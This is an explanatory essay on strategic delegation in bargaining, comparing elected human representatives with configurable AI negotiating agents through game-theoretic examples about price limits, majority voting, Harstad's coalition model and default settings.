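# Electing a Negotiator and Configuring One: How AI Delegates Change the Incentive to Be Aggressive

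## Why would anyone send a negotiator tougher than themselves?

Strategic delegation is choosing a negotiator whose preferences differ from one's own to gain a bargaining advantage. Economists and political scientists have studied it mostly among people. For example, a car dealer pays its sales staff commission only above a certain price, or a country elects a leader who will hold out longer than most of its voters would. In each case, a principal hands a negotiation to a delegate and wants that delegate to be less willing to concede than the principal is. The counterpart is the other side's principal together with its delegate.

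Firms can now also authorise AI agents built on large language models, which read and write text, to negotiate purchases for them. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a paper on supply-chain contracts, these agents' offers, concessions and acceptances directly determine the terms. Before an agent starts, its principal has to choose its settings, which are its model, instructions, goals and limits. A faithful setting gives the agent the principal's true preferences and limits. An aggressive setting makes it demand more, concede less or accept more risk of no deal than the principal would. Automation also lets a firm bargain with suppliers too small to justify a human negotiator, so a good or bad choice of settings is repeated across many contracts.

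### Why a negotiator who cannot give way does better

A tougher delegate will sometimes refuse a deal that the principal would gladly have taken. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, explained why sending one can still be worthwhile.

The economist Thomas Schelling considered a buyer and a seller who know everything about each other. Many prices would suit both of them better than no sale. Whatever price one of them insists on, the other knows they would accept a slightly worse one, so "there is no resting place." The talks end when one side concedes because it expects the other not to. A negotiator who visibly cannot concede therefore has an advantage over one who can.

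His example is a house worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. A seller who knows what the house is worth to the buyer will not believe a mere claim that $16,000 is the maximum. But suppose the buyer makes a legally enforceable bet with a third party, and will lose $5,000 if the price is over $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost the buyer $22,000, more than the house is worth to them. A seller who sees the bet can take $16,000 or keep the house. The bet has made $16,000 the buyer's real limit, meaning the worst terms that a negotiator will accept.

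A delegate can serve the same purpose as the bet, and Schelling described two ways this can happen. First, the agent may carry instructions that are hard to change and that the other side can see. He imagined a purchasing agent whose board has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. If the seller knows this, haggling is pointless. Second, the agent may have incentives of its own. An insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than the motorist it insures, because it has a reputation to protect in future accident cases. Elected hard-liners look more like the insurer, because they hold their views without anyone's instructions, while an AI agent with a price floor in its instructions looks more like the purchasing agent.

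Economists call the underlying idea commitment, which means binding yourself to a course of action in a way that the counterpart believes and responds to. Schelling acknowledged that commitment can backfire. If two people bargain by post and each signs a binding final offer before the other's letter arrives, both may be stuck with incompatible positions. The result is an impasse, a negotiation that ends without a deal even though a deal would have benefited both principals.

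Schelling offered no measurements in his essay, which became a chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. He argued from cases, such as union leaders who stir up their members before wage talks so that they cannot come back with less. He also conceded that an observer can seldom tell a deliberate use of the tactic from an accidental one. *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, his short 1993 memoir, recalls that he had the idea as a graduate student and then saw it constantly at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. Myerson's *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009) credits the book with pushing game theorists to take commitment seriously, after an earlier generation had assumed the problem away. None of this shows how often people actually send tougher negotiators, or how well they do by it.

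### A worked example: one price between 0 and 100

In an invented example, a seller would accept anything above 0 for an item, and a buyer would pay up to 100. Each sends a delegate with a limit, which is the lowest price the seller's delegate will accept or the highest price the buyer's delegate will pay. The delegates discover each other's limits and agree on the price halfway between them. If the seller's delegate has a higher limit than the buyer's, there is no deal.

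| Seller's limit | Buyer's limit | Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (faithful) | 100 (faithful) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 100 (faithful) | 70 | 70 | 30 |
| 40 | 60 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 55 | 45 | no deal | 0 | 0 |

If both delegates are given their side's true limit, 0 for the seller and 100 for the buyer, they split the difference and the price is 50. If the seller instead gives the delegate a limit of 40, the delegates split the range from 40 to 100, and the price rises to 70. The seller gains 20 even though the item is worth the same to both sides as before. If the buyer responds with a limit of 60, the range shrinks to 40 to 60 and the price falls back to 50. If the seller then raises the limit to 55 and the buyer lowers theirs to 45, no price is acceptable to both delegates, and the two sides lose a deal worth a combined 100 to them.

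Splitting the difference is a reasonable simplification. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, gives the example of a house that the owner would sell for £50,000 and a buyer would pay up to £70,000 for, and expects a price of about £60,000 if the two are equally impatient. Raising the limit has a similar effect in the formal model of Cai and Cont (2001), *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining*, where a seller pays a delegate only for what he obtains above a minimum price. The sale price is *r*(*s* − *z*) + *z*, where *s* is the buyer's valuation, *z* the minimum price and *r* the share of the remaining gains that the delegate can win. With *r* at one half, *s* at 100 and *z* at 40, the price is 70.

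Each side therefore gains by distorting its limit while the other stays faithful, and the seller has no reason to stop at 40. Every extra point on the seller's limit adds half a point to the price until the limit reaches the buyer's. Against a faithful buyer, a limit of 90 gives a price of 95. The buyer can reason the same way.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which nobody gains by changing only their own. The game here is between the principals, who each pick a delegate or its settings before the delegates meet. Faithful limits are not an equilibrium of this game. Neither are a seller's limit of 40 and a buyer's limit of 60, because the seller could move to 59 and get 59.50. If the delegates trade, the limits are in equilibrium only when they are equal, for instance both at 20, 50 or 70, and the equilibrium condition doesn't determine which. There is also an equilibrium with no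 trade. If the seller insists on 100 and the buyer on 0, neither can gain by giving way alone.

When both sides distort by the same amount, the price is back at 50 and neither has gained. If one side distorts more, it gains at the other's expense, but the total to share stays at 100. Distortion also shrinks the margin for error. With faithful limits, either side could misjudge by a long way and still get a deal, whereas with both limits at 50, a misjudgement of one point ends the talks.

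In a small game from Myerson, two people can each be friendly or aggressive. If both are friendly, they get 50 each; if both are aggressive, they get 20 each; and someone who is friendly to an aggressive partner gets nothing. Mutual aggression and mutual friendliness are both equilibria. Neither person can escape mutual aggression alone, but two people who expect each other to be friendly can stay friendly. In the price example, however, a seller who is certain that the buyer will use a faithful limit has an incentive to set 90.

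So far the seller has known the buyer's true maximum. Usually sellers do not, and then even one-sided toughness loses some deals. Suppose, still as an illustration, that the buyer's maximum is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, that the buyer's delegate uses it faithfully, and that the seller must set a limit without knowing it. With a limit of 0, the average price is 25. With a limit of 33, the seller loses the roughly one-third of buyers whose maximum is lower but sells to the rest at an average of 50, which makes about 33 per attempt. This is the seller's best limit, because above it the lost sales cost more than the higher prices bring in. The seller is a third better off than with a limit of 0, but a third of the deals are lost. Those were the least valuable deals, so about 11 per cent of the total gains from trade are lost with them.

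Cai and Cont report a starker case from a fuller model, in which the seller must also motivate the delegate to work. With one set of values they considered reasonable, the minimum price prevents a deal 39 per cent of the time and destroys 16 per cent of the total gains, yet the seller's expected payoff is more than 65 per cent higher than without strategic use of the contract. These figures depend on their assumptions, and they show how much toughness could be worth in about the best case for it, where only the seller has a delegate and the buyer is not tough in return.

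### What the gain depends on

The move from 50 to 70 needs three things to be true, and it fails if any of them is missing.

The delegate must really hold the tougher aim. If the seller's delegate says "40" but would take 5, a buyer's delegate who finds this out will split the difference from a much lower point. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, give an example in which the toughness is real. One player can propose a split of $5 for himself and $1 for the other, or the reverse, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. A recipient playing in person will take the $1 rather than nothing, and the proposer knows it. Suppose the recipient instead hires a delegate who is paid only for refusing the low offer or accepting the high one. This delegate really prefers to refuse the $1, so a proposer who sees the contract offers the $5, and the recipient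 comes out ahead as long as the delegate costs less than $4.

The counterpart must also react to the commitment. The proposer in that game changes the offer because of the contract, and a proposer who ignored it would offer $1 and be refused. In the price example, if the buyer's delegate can make only a single take-it-or-leave-it offer of 30, a seller's limit of 40 does not raise the offer, and the seller loses the 30. Schelling called commitment a "needless surrender of flexibility" unless the other side can see and understand it. Later theorists have found exceptions, which matter a good deal when outsiders cannot inspect a delegate's settings.

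Finally, the principal must not overrule the delegate. Suppose the seller's delegate holds at 40, and the buyer stalls and then calls the seller directly, who would take anything above 0. If the seller would give in, a buyer who foresees this will bargain as if the limit were 0 from the start. Schelling noticed the same weakness in his bet. The seller of the house could offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third party with nothing. Muthoo argues that commitment works only if a bargainer would lose enough by backing down, and that when both sides are committed, the one that would lose less is more likely to back down. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) models what bargainers lose by conceding, and finds that those who are familiar with each other agree at once, while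 other equilibria involve delay. Commitment on both sides therefore does not always prevent a deal.

Cai and Cont assume that buyers see the delegate's contract perfectly and that nobody can renegotiate it. This is a tolerable approximation for a posted commission scheme at a dealership, but it may be a large assumption for other delegates.

### Harsh instructions that are not strategic

People may also overstate their wishes to an AI for a reason unrelated to the counterpart, which is that the AI would otherwise follow those wishes too weakly. Overstating them only for this reason is corrective exaggeration. Suppose a different seller would rather keep the item than sell below 40, and trial runs have shown that the AI agent tends to give way about 10 points below the floor in its instructions. The seller writes 50 so that the agent's limit in the talks matches the seller's real limit of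 40.

Strategic distortion, by contrast, gives the delegate aims or limits that differ from the principal's own in order to change how the counterpart behaves. One way to tell the two motives apart is to ask what instruction the principal would write if the counterpart could not respond. Against a fixed offer of 30, the seller with the lenient agent would still write 50, because an instruction of 40 would let the agent accept 30, which is worse for this seller than no sale. The seller in the main example, who would be happy to accept 30, would drop the limit of 40. Both motives can contribute to the same limit, and someone who sees only "never go below 50" cannot tell which one produced it.

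### Elected delegates and AI delegates

Nearly all of the theory above is about people and institutions, such as boards, unions, legislatures and sales staff. Applying it to AI agents is an inference, and delegating to an AI differs from electing a representative in five ways relevant to that inference.

- Changing an AI's settings costs next to nothing, whereas replacing a representative takes an election.
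- A principal can adjust a setting by small steps, from 40 to 41 if need be, whereas voters choose among the few candidates who stand.
- A principal can change the settings from one minute to the next, whereas a representative usually serves a term.
- The counterpart may never see an AI's settings, whereas candidates campaign in public.
- One person can choose an AI's settings, whereas it takes a majority to elect a representative.

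## Does it matter that one person chooses instead of a majority?

In another invented example, five sellers each have one item to sell to the same buyer, who will pay up to 60 for each. The sellers disagree about how tough a negotiator should be, and each would choose a different limit if deciding alone: 0, 10, 20, 50 and 80. They agree to send one delegate for all five sales and to choose its limit by majority vote, much as a district elects a representative.

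### The median voter

If each seller votes for whichever limit is closer to their own favourite, a limit of 20 beats every alternative. Against 10, it wins the votes of the sellers who prefer 20, 50 and 80. Against 50, it wins the votes of those who prefer 0, 10 and 20. This is an example of the median voter theorem. When the options lie along one line and people prefer options nearer to their own ideal, the ideal of the median voter, the one in the middle, wins any head-to-head vote. How far away the other voters' ideals are makes no difference, so the sellers would still choose 20 if the one who prefers 80 switched to 800.

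Anthony Downs predicted in 1957 that two parties that care only about winning will both offer what the median voter wants. Besley and Coate (1995), in *An Economic Model of Representative Democracy*, point out that this prediction usually fails when a decision has two or more dimensions, because there is then generally no option that a majority prefers to every other. A group that could choose a price limit by majority vote may therefore find no clear winner when it votes on price, delivery date and warranty together.

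Electing a negotiator is less straightforward than voting on a number, because voters care about the outcome the negotiator gets. *Strategic Voting and Conservatism in Legislative Elections* (Klumpp, 2010) models districts that each elect one legislator. A randomly chosen legislator then proposes a policy, which needs a majority to replace the status quo. Klumpp proved that each district's election has the same result as if its median voter had picked the delegate alone. The elections therefore reduce to a game between median voters, with the same structure as the game between principals in the price example, so majority voting does not by itself prevent strategic delegation.

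The median voters in this model sometimes choose people unlike themselves. A legislator who wants to move policy 10 steps from the status quo will vote for anything up to 20 steps, because 20 is no further from 10 than 0 is. One who wants 7 steps will refuse anything beyond 14. A voter whose ideal is 10 may therefore prefer the legislator who wants 7, who would vote against a proposal of 20, even though policy will move only 7 steps if that legislator makes the proposal. Klumpp shows that the protection outweighs this drawback when districts differ enough from one another.

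### Voters can choose only among those who stand

A district can elect a hard bargainer only if one runs. In Besley and Coate's model, any citizen can run for office at a cost, and the winner carries out the policy he or she prefers, since voters do not believe promises to do anything else. Two candidates will run against each other only if they would split the vote evenly and half of what each would gain by beating the other covers the cost of running, so two people with nearly the same views will not both run.

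Suppose only the sellers who prefer 0 and 50 are willing to act as the common delegate. The seller who prefers 20 is closer to 0, so the milder candidate, who prefers 0, wins by three votes to two. Each item then sells for 30, halfway between 0 and 60, instead of the 40 that a limit of 20 would have brought.

Making it easier to run for office does not always help. *The Citizen-Candidate Model with Imperfect Policy Control* (Aytimur, Boukouras and Schwager, 2015) considers a government that must compromise with an outside power, such as a lender that attaches conditions to debt relief. Say the median voter wants a policy of 40, the outside power wants 60, and the result falls halfway between the outside power and the election winner. The median voter then needs a winner who wants 20. This is the same correction as writing 50 in the instructions for an AI agent that tends to give way by 10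 points. *Lobbying and welfare in a representative democracy* (Besley and Coate, 1997) finds that voters can similarly restrain lobbyists by backing candidates whose preferences offset the lobbyists' influence.

With these numbers, and with voters whose dislike of a policy rises evenly with its distance from their ideal, the results of Aytimur and colleagues imply that two candidates will run against each other only if they would end up at least 20 apart, for instance at 30 and 50. If they would end up closer, one of them would rather lose. For example, a candidate who wants 25 and would end up at 42.5 prefers the 37.5 that an opponent who wants 15 would get. So no candidate in a contested election would deliver the 40 that the median voter wants, however little it costs to run. By contrast, a user who needs an agent with a limit of 20 can set that limit even if nobody holds that position.

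American evidence suggests that the supply of candidates matters in practice. *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?* (Lee, Moretti and Butler 2004) found that when a congressional district became much more Democratic for outside reasons, the two parties' nominees did not both move to the left. Voters chose between the positions on offer and did little to change them. *A Replication of "Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?"* (Button 2018) extended the data to the 2012 election, used newer statistical methods and got the same result. Both studies show that voters have limited control over a representative's positions in general, but they concern how legislators vote, not how hard they bargain.

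### Harstad's model: a better bargainer or a more welcome partner

Schelling's argument implies that voters should pick delegates who are reluctant to make a deal. Other economists have argued that voters do better with delegates who like public spending, because such delegates are easier to bring into a winning coalition. *Strategic Delegation and Voting Rules* (Harstad 2008, published in the *Journal of Public Economics* in 2010) combines both motives in a four-step model.

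1. Each district elects a delegate. If the district values a joint project at *v*, its delegate values it at *v* + *d*. A delegate with a negative *d* leans toward the status quo, and one with a positive *d* is an enthusiast.
2. Chance then shifts what the project is worth to each district. Voters have to choose before they know which delegates will turn out to be the keenest.
3. One delegate, picked at random, assembles a coalition just large enough to pass the project. The majority requirement *m* is the share of delegates that this takes.
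4. The coalition's members bargain over the project and over payments between districts. Delegates outside the coalition cannot stop the project, and their districts pay the highest tax the rules allow, *T*.

In the bargaining, a member's district pays its delegate's valuation minus an amount that is the same for every member. The payment is

*t* = *v* + *d* − (*δ*/*m*)[(1 − *m*)*T* + *V*],

where *V* is the coalition's total valuation and *δ*, a number below 1, reflects the advantage of whoever makes the proposal. If a district sends a delegate who is one point less keen, it pays one point less. This is Schelling's effect.

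But the coalition is made up of the delegates with the highest valuations, because they need the least compensation. A more reluctant delegate is therefore more likely to be left out of the coalition, in which case the district pays *T*.

In an invented example that ignores the proposer's advantage, the project is worth 10 to every district and the highest tax is also 10. If half the delegates are enough, a district outside the majority gets 10 in value, pays 10 in tax and ends up with nothing. That tax goes to the districts in the majority, which end up with 20 each. If the rule requires 80 per cent, fewer outsiders are taxed and more members share the money, so each member's district ends up with 12.5. Under unanimity there are no outsiders, and every district gets 10.

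Now suppose one district sends a delegate who values the project at 8. The district gains 2 if that delegate gets into the coalition. When half the delegates are enough, the district benefits only if the delegate's reluctance cuts the chance of getting in by less than an eleventh, since it risks losing 20 to gain 2. When the rule requires 80 per cent, the district can tolerate a cut of about a seventh. Under unanimity, a reluctant delegate cannot be excluded. A larger requirement also makes any given delegate more likely to be in the coalition, and reluctance is useful only there.

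As the requirement rises, districts therefore move from choosing enthusiasts to choosing delegates biased toward the status quo. If unanimity would make them choose reluctant delegates, the two motives cancel at some requirement below unanimity. Under that rule, the district does best by choosing a delegate who shares the median voter's preferences, even though every voter is thinking strategically.

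The rule that leads to the best decisions about projects is slightly different. Any coalition that leaves someone out ignores the costs to outsiders, so faithful delegates approve too many projects. Delegates who are somewhat less keen on projects than their voters correct this. In Harstad's solution the gap is *h*(1 − *m*)/2, where *h* is the spread of the chance differences between districts and *m* is the share of districts that must agree. With a spread of 4 and a three-quarters requirement, the gap is half a point. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell argued for unanimity in 1896, and Harstad agrees that it would be best if delegates were faithful, but it also gives voters the most reason to choose unfaithful ones.

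Two other results bear on the comparison with AI. If districts cannot pay one another and the project can only pass or fail, no district gains from a biased delegate. If the delegate also makes decisions at home, as a government minister does, the bias harms the district there, so the distortion is milder.

Harstad points to the European Union as evidence. Its Council of Ministers typically needs unanimity or a large majority, and observers have found it more attached to the status quo than the Commission and the Parliament, which use simple majorities. These impressions fit the model but are not a test of it. Harstad also notes that Council members are primarily domestic politicians, which complicates the comparison.

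### One vote among thousands, or the only vote

In most of the voting equilibria in Besley and Coate's model, no single vote changes any candidate's chances, so they have to assume that people vote as though their vote might count. In a district of 100,001 voters where everyone else votes by tossing a coin, the chance that one vote breaks a tie is about 1 in 400. If everyone else instead has a 51 percent chance of voting for the same candidate, it is less than 1 in 100 billion.

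Suppose the right delegate is worth 20 points to a voter. In the coin-toss district, voting for that delegate is worth 0.05 points on average, whereas a user who sets the right limit for an AI agent gets the full 20. The user therefore has a much stronger reason to work out which limit gives the best result and to avoid one that prevents a deal. According to *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of personal AI agents, someone who delegates a refund dispute or the sale of a bicycle gives the agent authority to bind them, private information and a stake in the outcome. A voter can choose a hard-liner because they like how one sounds, with almost no effect on their own result, but a seller who sets an agent's limit that way may fail to sell the bicycle.

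A person with the only vote has more reason to be tough as a strategy and less reason to be tough for show. In theory, either effect could be larger, but users who understand the risk of an impasse would probably avoid setting limits that are likely to cause one.

Users do not always hand over the decision, though. In the multi-party negotiations in *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people preferred an AI adviser, which suggests moves for them to approve, to a delegate that acts alone. The paper tentatively suggests that they accepted the extra mental effort to keep a sense of control. An adviser told to accept no less than 40 does not commit its user, who can still accept 30, so users who want to stay in charge give up much of the advantage that Schelling described.

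### What a majority filters out

The five sellers now compare their common delegate, whose limit is 20, with five separate AI agents, each using its own seller's preferred limit. The buyer's limit is still 60, and each price falls halfway between the two limits.

| Seller's preferred limit | Price with own agent | Price with common delegate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 40 |
| 10 | 35 | 40 |
| 20 | 40 | 40 |
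| 50 | 55 | 40 |
| 80 | no deal | 40 |
| Total | 160 | 200 |

The common delegate closes all five sales, while the separate agents close four. The vote eliminates the limit of 80, as well as the limits of 0 and 10, which were costing their owners money. Only the seller who prefers 50 does better with a separate agent, getting 55 by being tough while staying within what the buyer will pay.

Whether the lost sale is a waste depends on why the fifth seller set a limit of 80. If all five would sell for anything above 0, the limit is an aggressive setting, and it costs that seller 40. If the item is worth 80 to that seller, the limit reflects its true value, and not selling is the right result. In that case, the common delegate sells the item for 40, even though the seller values it at 80.

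Majority voting can also make things worse. If the sellers preferred limits of 0, 50, 70, 80 and 90, the median would be 70 and the common delegate would sell nothing, while separate agents would still close two sales. Voting removes preferences that are extreme relative to the group, so it produces a moderate delegate only if most members are moderate.

In an experiment by Hamman, Weber and Woon (2011), groups elected one member to decide everyone's contributions to a shared good. The groups chose public-spirited leaders, replaced those who failed to bring about full contributions, and ended up providing the good in full. In some cases, though, a bare majority exploited the contributions of everyone else. The leaders were dividing costs within a group, not bargaining with an outsider, so the experiment helps show how elections select people but provides little evidence about how tough they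 would be with outsiders.

When each person has their own agent, nobody else has to agree to the choice, so extreme preferences that a majority vote would filter out still get represented. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* cites 2025 work by Imas and colleagues in which outcomes still varied substantially between principals after they had delegated to AI.

### When a tough negotiator gets left out

Harstad's reluctant delegates risk having a coalition form without them, and sellers with rivals similarly risk losing the sale. Suppose two sellers offer identical items, and a faithful buyer who will pay up to 100 needs only one. The buyer sees both agents' limits, chooses the seller with the lower one, and pays the price halfway between that limit and 100. A seller with a limit of 40 sells nothing if the rival's limit is 0. If the rival's limit is 40, a seller with a limit of 39 makes the sale at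 69.50.

Sellers can gain by undercutting each other even below a limit of 0. When both have a limit of 0, each makes half the sales at a price of 50, or 25 on average. If one switches to an agent with a limit of −10, which would in principle pay the buyer to take the item, that seller wins every sale at 45. This can continue until the price reaches 0. Competition pushes sellers toward agents that are keener to sell than the sellers are, just as a low majority requirement pushes districts toward enthusiasts.

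Harstad's logic doesn't carry over exactly to markets. A district outside the coalition pays a tax for a project it had no say in, whereas a seller who misses a sale keeps the item. Exclusion therefore hurts a seller less, and sellers whose items differ also face less competition.

Bargaining between two parties who can deal only with each other is like a vote that requires unanimity. Neither side can go ahead without the other, so a delegate can't be left out for being too reluctant. The price also serves as the side payment that Harstad's argument needs. Much everyday bargaining works this way. In a dispute over an airline refund or a medical bill, for example, the customer can't take the claim to another company. These negotiations lack the political incentive to choose enthusiastic delegates, which leaves only the incentive to choose tough ones.

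### Firms, governments and shared defaults

Groups, not individuals, will configure many AI agents. A company's purchasing committee or a government department may jointly decide what limits its agents use, and then much of the electoral analysis applies. Each member of a small committee has real influence. If the other four members of a five-person committee each vote by coin toss, the fifth member's vote decides the outcome three times in eight.

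The rule for approving a deal can make the group tougher than its median member. Suppose the five sellers jointly own one item, and their agent must bring any deal back for a vote. If three sellers must approve, the effective limit is 20. If four must approve, the limit is 50, and the price rises from 40 to 55. If all five must approve, the limit is 80 and there is no deal. Harstad discusses a 1997 argument by Haller and Holden that groups can use such ratification rules to gain bargaining power. A firm can therefore make its agent tougher by changing who must approve a deal, without changing the agent's instructions.

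A provider's default setting is another form of shared choice. If thousands of sellers use the same negotiating agent and never change its settings, they share one limit, as the five sellers shared one delegate, but nobody voted for that limit. A provider that earns a fee on each closed deal has a reason to set the default low, while one that advertises high sale prices has a reason to set it high.

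Users with unusual preferences are the most likely to avoid a default. In the model in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people either decide for themselves, with or without gathering more information, or delegate to a generative AI whose choices suit the typical user. When the AI's errors average out across problems, people with more atypical preferences are less likely to delegate, unless they believe the AI is already biased toward their preferences. Applied to a default limit of 20, this suggests that the seller who prefers 80 would be the first of the five to opt out, and the default would moderate only the sellers who keep it.

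People who keep the default limit may still be badly served. American agency law, as *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* summarises it, requires an agent to act loyally for its principal's benefit and only within its authority. A default of 20 suits a seller who is indifferent between limits, but not one who needs 50 to cover costs and has not noticed the setting.

A shared default can also stop sellers from competing. If two rival sellers use a provider whose default limit is 40, neither undercuts the other and the faithful buyer pays 70. Either seller could gain by lowering its limit to 39, so this lasts only while both keep the default or the provider prevents them from changing it.

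When one person chooses the default for everyone, a mistake also affects everyone. Against the buyer whose limit is 60, a default of 59 earns each of the five sellers 59.50, but a default of 61 loses all five sales. Five people choosing separately would be unlikely to all make the same mistake.

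## Do cheap and finely adjustable settings invite more distortion?

A principal who uses an AI negotiator does not have to find a suitable person and pay a salary. The principal can also make the agent tough in one negotiation without putting a tough person in charge of anything else, and can reuse the same settings for thousands of deals. Whether these advantages lead to more distortion depends on how much the principal gains from a tougher limit, which the price example can show.

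### What each point of toughness earns

The seller's best limit was about 33 against a faithful buyer whose limit was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and a formula gives what the seller earns with other limits. Game theorists know the rule of settling halfway between the two limits from sealed-bid bargaining. *The sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) analyses it for a buyer and seller who each know only their own valuation.

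Suppose the seller sets a limit of *c*. The chance of a deal is (100 − *c*)/100. Buyers who do deal have limits between *c* and 100, which average (100 + *c*)/2. The price is halfway between that and *c*, so it averages (100 + 3*c*)/4. Multiplying the chance of a deal by the average price gives the seller's expected gain:

(100 − *c*)/100 × (100 + 3*c*)/4 = (5000 + 100*c* − 1.5*c*²)/200.

| Seller's limit | Deals closed | Average price in a deal | Seller's expected gain | Buyer's expected gain |
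|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (faithful) | 100% | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 20 | 80% | 40 | 32 | 16 |
| 33.3 | 67% | 50 | 33.3 | 11.1 |
| 60 | 40% | 70 | 28 | 4 |

The gain peaks at 33.3 because each extra point of toughness brings a smaller benefit and a larger loss than the one before. At a limit of 20, one more point raises the price by half a point in the 80 per cent of cases that still end in a deal, for an average gain of 0.40. It also loses the one buyer in 100 whose limit is about 20, for an average loss of 0.20. At a limit of 60, the same extra point gains 0.20 and loses 0.60.

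Buyers can easily adjust their agents too. Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983) showed in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* that in equilibrium each side's offer depends on its own true limit and on what it believes about the other side's. If all buyers tell their agents to pay no more than half of what the item is worth to them, the seller faces limits between 0 and 50, and its best reply falls from 33.3 to 16.7. The seller then makes 16.7 on average, less than the 25 it would have made if both sides had set faithful limits. So when the seller is unsure of the buyer's limit, a tougher buyer gives the seller a reason to be milder.

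### Small steps can lead up or down

A seller who must choose among existing people may not find anyone whose limit is 33.3. If the toughest candidate available has a limit of 20, the seller picks that candidate and earns 32. With an AI agent, the seller can set the limit at 33.3, which earns only 1.3 more but costs the buyer 4.9 and loses another 13 deals in every 100. In this example, the small pool of candidates kept the seller from being more aggressive, and a finely adjustable agent removes that restraint.

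Now suppose the only candidates are a faithful one, with a limit of 0, and a hard-liner with a limit of 60. The seller chooses the hard-liner, whose expected payoff for the seller is 28, compared with 25 for the faithful candidate. Any hard-liner with a limit below 66.7 would also beat the faithful candidate. A finely adjustable AI agent makes this seller less aggressive, because the seller can lower the limit from 60 to 33.3. The seller then gains 5.3, the buyer gains 7.1, and the share of talks that end in a deal rises from 40 to 67 per cent.

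Either situation could arise in an election, depending on who stands.

Precision is worth very little near the best limit. A seller who can only use multiples of ten would pick 30 and make 33.25, less than a tenth of a point below the maximum. A seller whose limit is ten points off makes 0.75 less than the maximum. So having an option near the best limit matters much more to a principal than whether the options come in steps of one point or ten.

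Finding the right region may be harder than this example suggests, since real principals do not have a formula. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* tested a different adjustable setting, the patience written into an agent's instructions. In its supply-chain game, a deal loses value with every round of talks. A patience of 0.9 means the deal keeps 90 per cent of its value from one round to the next, and 0.7 means it keeps 70 per cent. Bargaining theory predicts that the more patient side gets more, so a principal might tell its agent to act as if the deal lost value more slowly than it does.

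The experimenters set the patience of agents built on nine models to 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4, and kept the other side at 0.9. They then calculated how much each setting would have earned a principal with a given true patience. When true patience was 0.7, overstating it as 0.9 worked best on average for seven of the nine seller models, but for only three of the nine buyer models. Four buyer models did best with the truthful setting, and two did best by understating patience as 0.4.

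For principals whose true patience was 0.9, the truthful setting was best for every seller model, while five of the nine buyer models did better with a lower one. We can learn little about exaggeration from this result because 0.9 was the highest value tested, so these principals had no tougher setting to try.

The paper also estimates what a principal could gain by choosing the best of the three values for each situation. With a true patience of 0.7, the average gain was about 67 payoff units for sellers and 41 for buyers, in a game where deals were on a scale of a few hundred. These are probably overestimates. Each situation had 15 negotiations per setting, and choosing the best setting after seeing the results counts some luck as gain. The agents also knew each other's stated patience, and only one side adjusted its setting. Still, the setting clearly affected payoffs, and the toughest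 value was often not the best one. So even if changing the setting is free, a principal has to run trials to find the best value, and may need new trials when the model changes.

### No search and no salary

In Koçkesen and Ok, hiring a delegate is worthwhile only below a certain price, and the same is true here. A limit of 33.3 earns the seller 8.3 more than a faithful one, so the seller stays faithful if finding and hiring a tougher negotiator costs 10 more than sending a faithful one. If changing the limit costs nothing, the seller distorts it however small the deal. When the item is worth at most $10 to any buyer, the advantage is about 83 cents, which is too little to justify looking for a special negotiator but enough to justify typing a different number.

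This comparison depends on the extra cost of a tough delegate. A firm that already employs a sales manager can tell the manager to hold out for 33.3 at no extra cost, so an AI agent changes little for that firm. Saving the salary encourages people to delegate more often, whether or not they distort.

More delegation can benefit both sides even if every agent is tough. If a human negotiator would cost the seller 40, the seller would not negotiate, because even the best limit brings in only 33.3. With a free agent set to 33.3, the talks take place and the two sides gain 44.4 between them, compared with 50 under faithful limits and nothing without talks. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) describes some economists' speculation about similar effects on a large scale, a "Coasean Singularity" in which AI agents dramatically cut the cost of finding partners and making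 agreements.

One drawback, according to the same paper, is that people can start and stop AI agents at will, so an agent may lack the stable reputation that makes promises believable. A tough agent that its owner can quickly replace may not convince anyone that it will hold out unless the owner's reputation is at stake.

Easier searching also helps the other side walk away. According to *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), AI agents may have lower search costs or know more about the products, and either could intensify competition between sellers. Competition pushes limits down, as it did with the two rival sellers earlier, so the calculation that leads to 33.3 fits best where buyers have no other seller to turn to.

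### A hard-liner for one deal only

Voters who elect a hawk for the sake of trade talks also hand that person the budget, the schools and everything else for a full term. As in Harstad's model, where a biased minister does harm at home, this makes toughness more expensive. Suppose each point on the representative's limit in the talks costs the district a quarter of a point in other business, because someone who refuses reasonable trade deals also refuses reasonable deals at home. The district's expected gain is then

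25 + 0.5*c* − 0.0075*c*² − 0.25*c*,

where the first three terms are the earlier formula rearranged. The best limit drops from 33.3 to 16.7. If each point costs half a point or more at home, the district does best with a faithful representative. A user who sets an AI agent for one deal does not bear this cost and can go all the way to 33.3.

Bundling can also produce a tougher negotiator than anyone wants. If the candidate with the best plan for the schools happens to have a limit of 60, voters may accept a poor trade negotiator to get that plan. Separating the two choices would let them pick a milder one. But when principals deliberately use toughness as a strategy, bundling usually limits how tough a negotiator they choose.

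Electricity regulation offers some evidence on what happens when voters can decide one issue separately. In some American states, voters elect the regulators who oversee electricity companies, while in others politicians appoint them. Besley and Coate (2003), in *Elected Versus Appointed Regulators*, argue that appointment bundles regulation with all the other issues in an election. Voters have only one vote, and most care more about other issues, so politicians can favor the industry without losing many votes. When regulators are elected, regulation is the main issue, and candidates have a reason to side with consumers.

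Besley's (2002) survey, *Elected versus Appointed Regulators*, reports that among 40 states that kept the same system for choosing regulators from 1960 to 1997, households paid about $60 a year less for electricity, at 1992 prices, where voters elected the regulators. States with elected regulators were also less likely to pass changes in electricity companies' costs on to customers.

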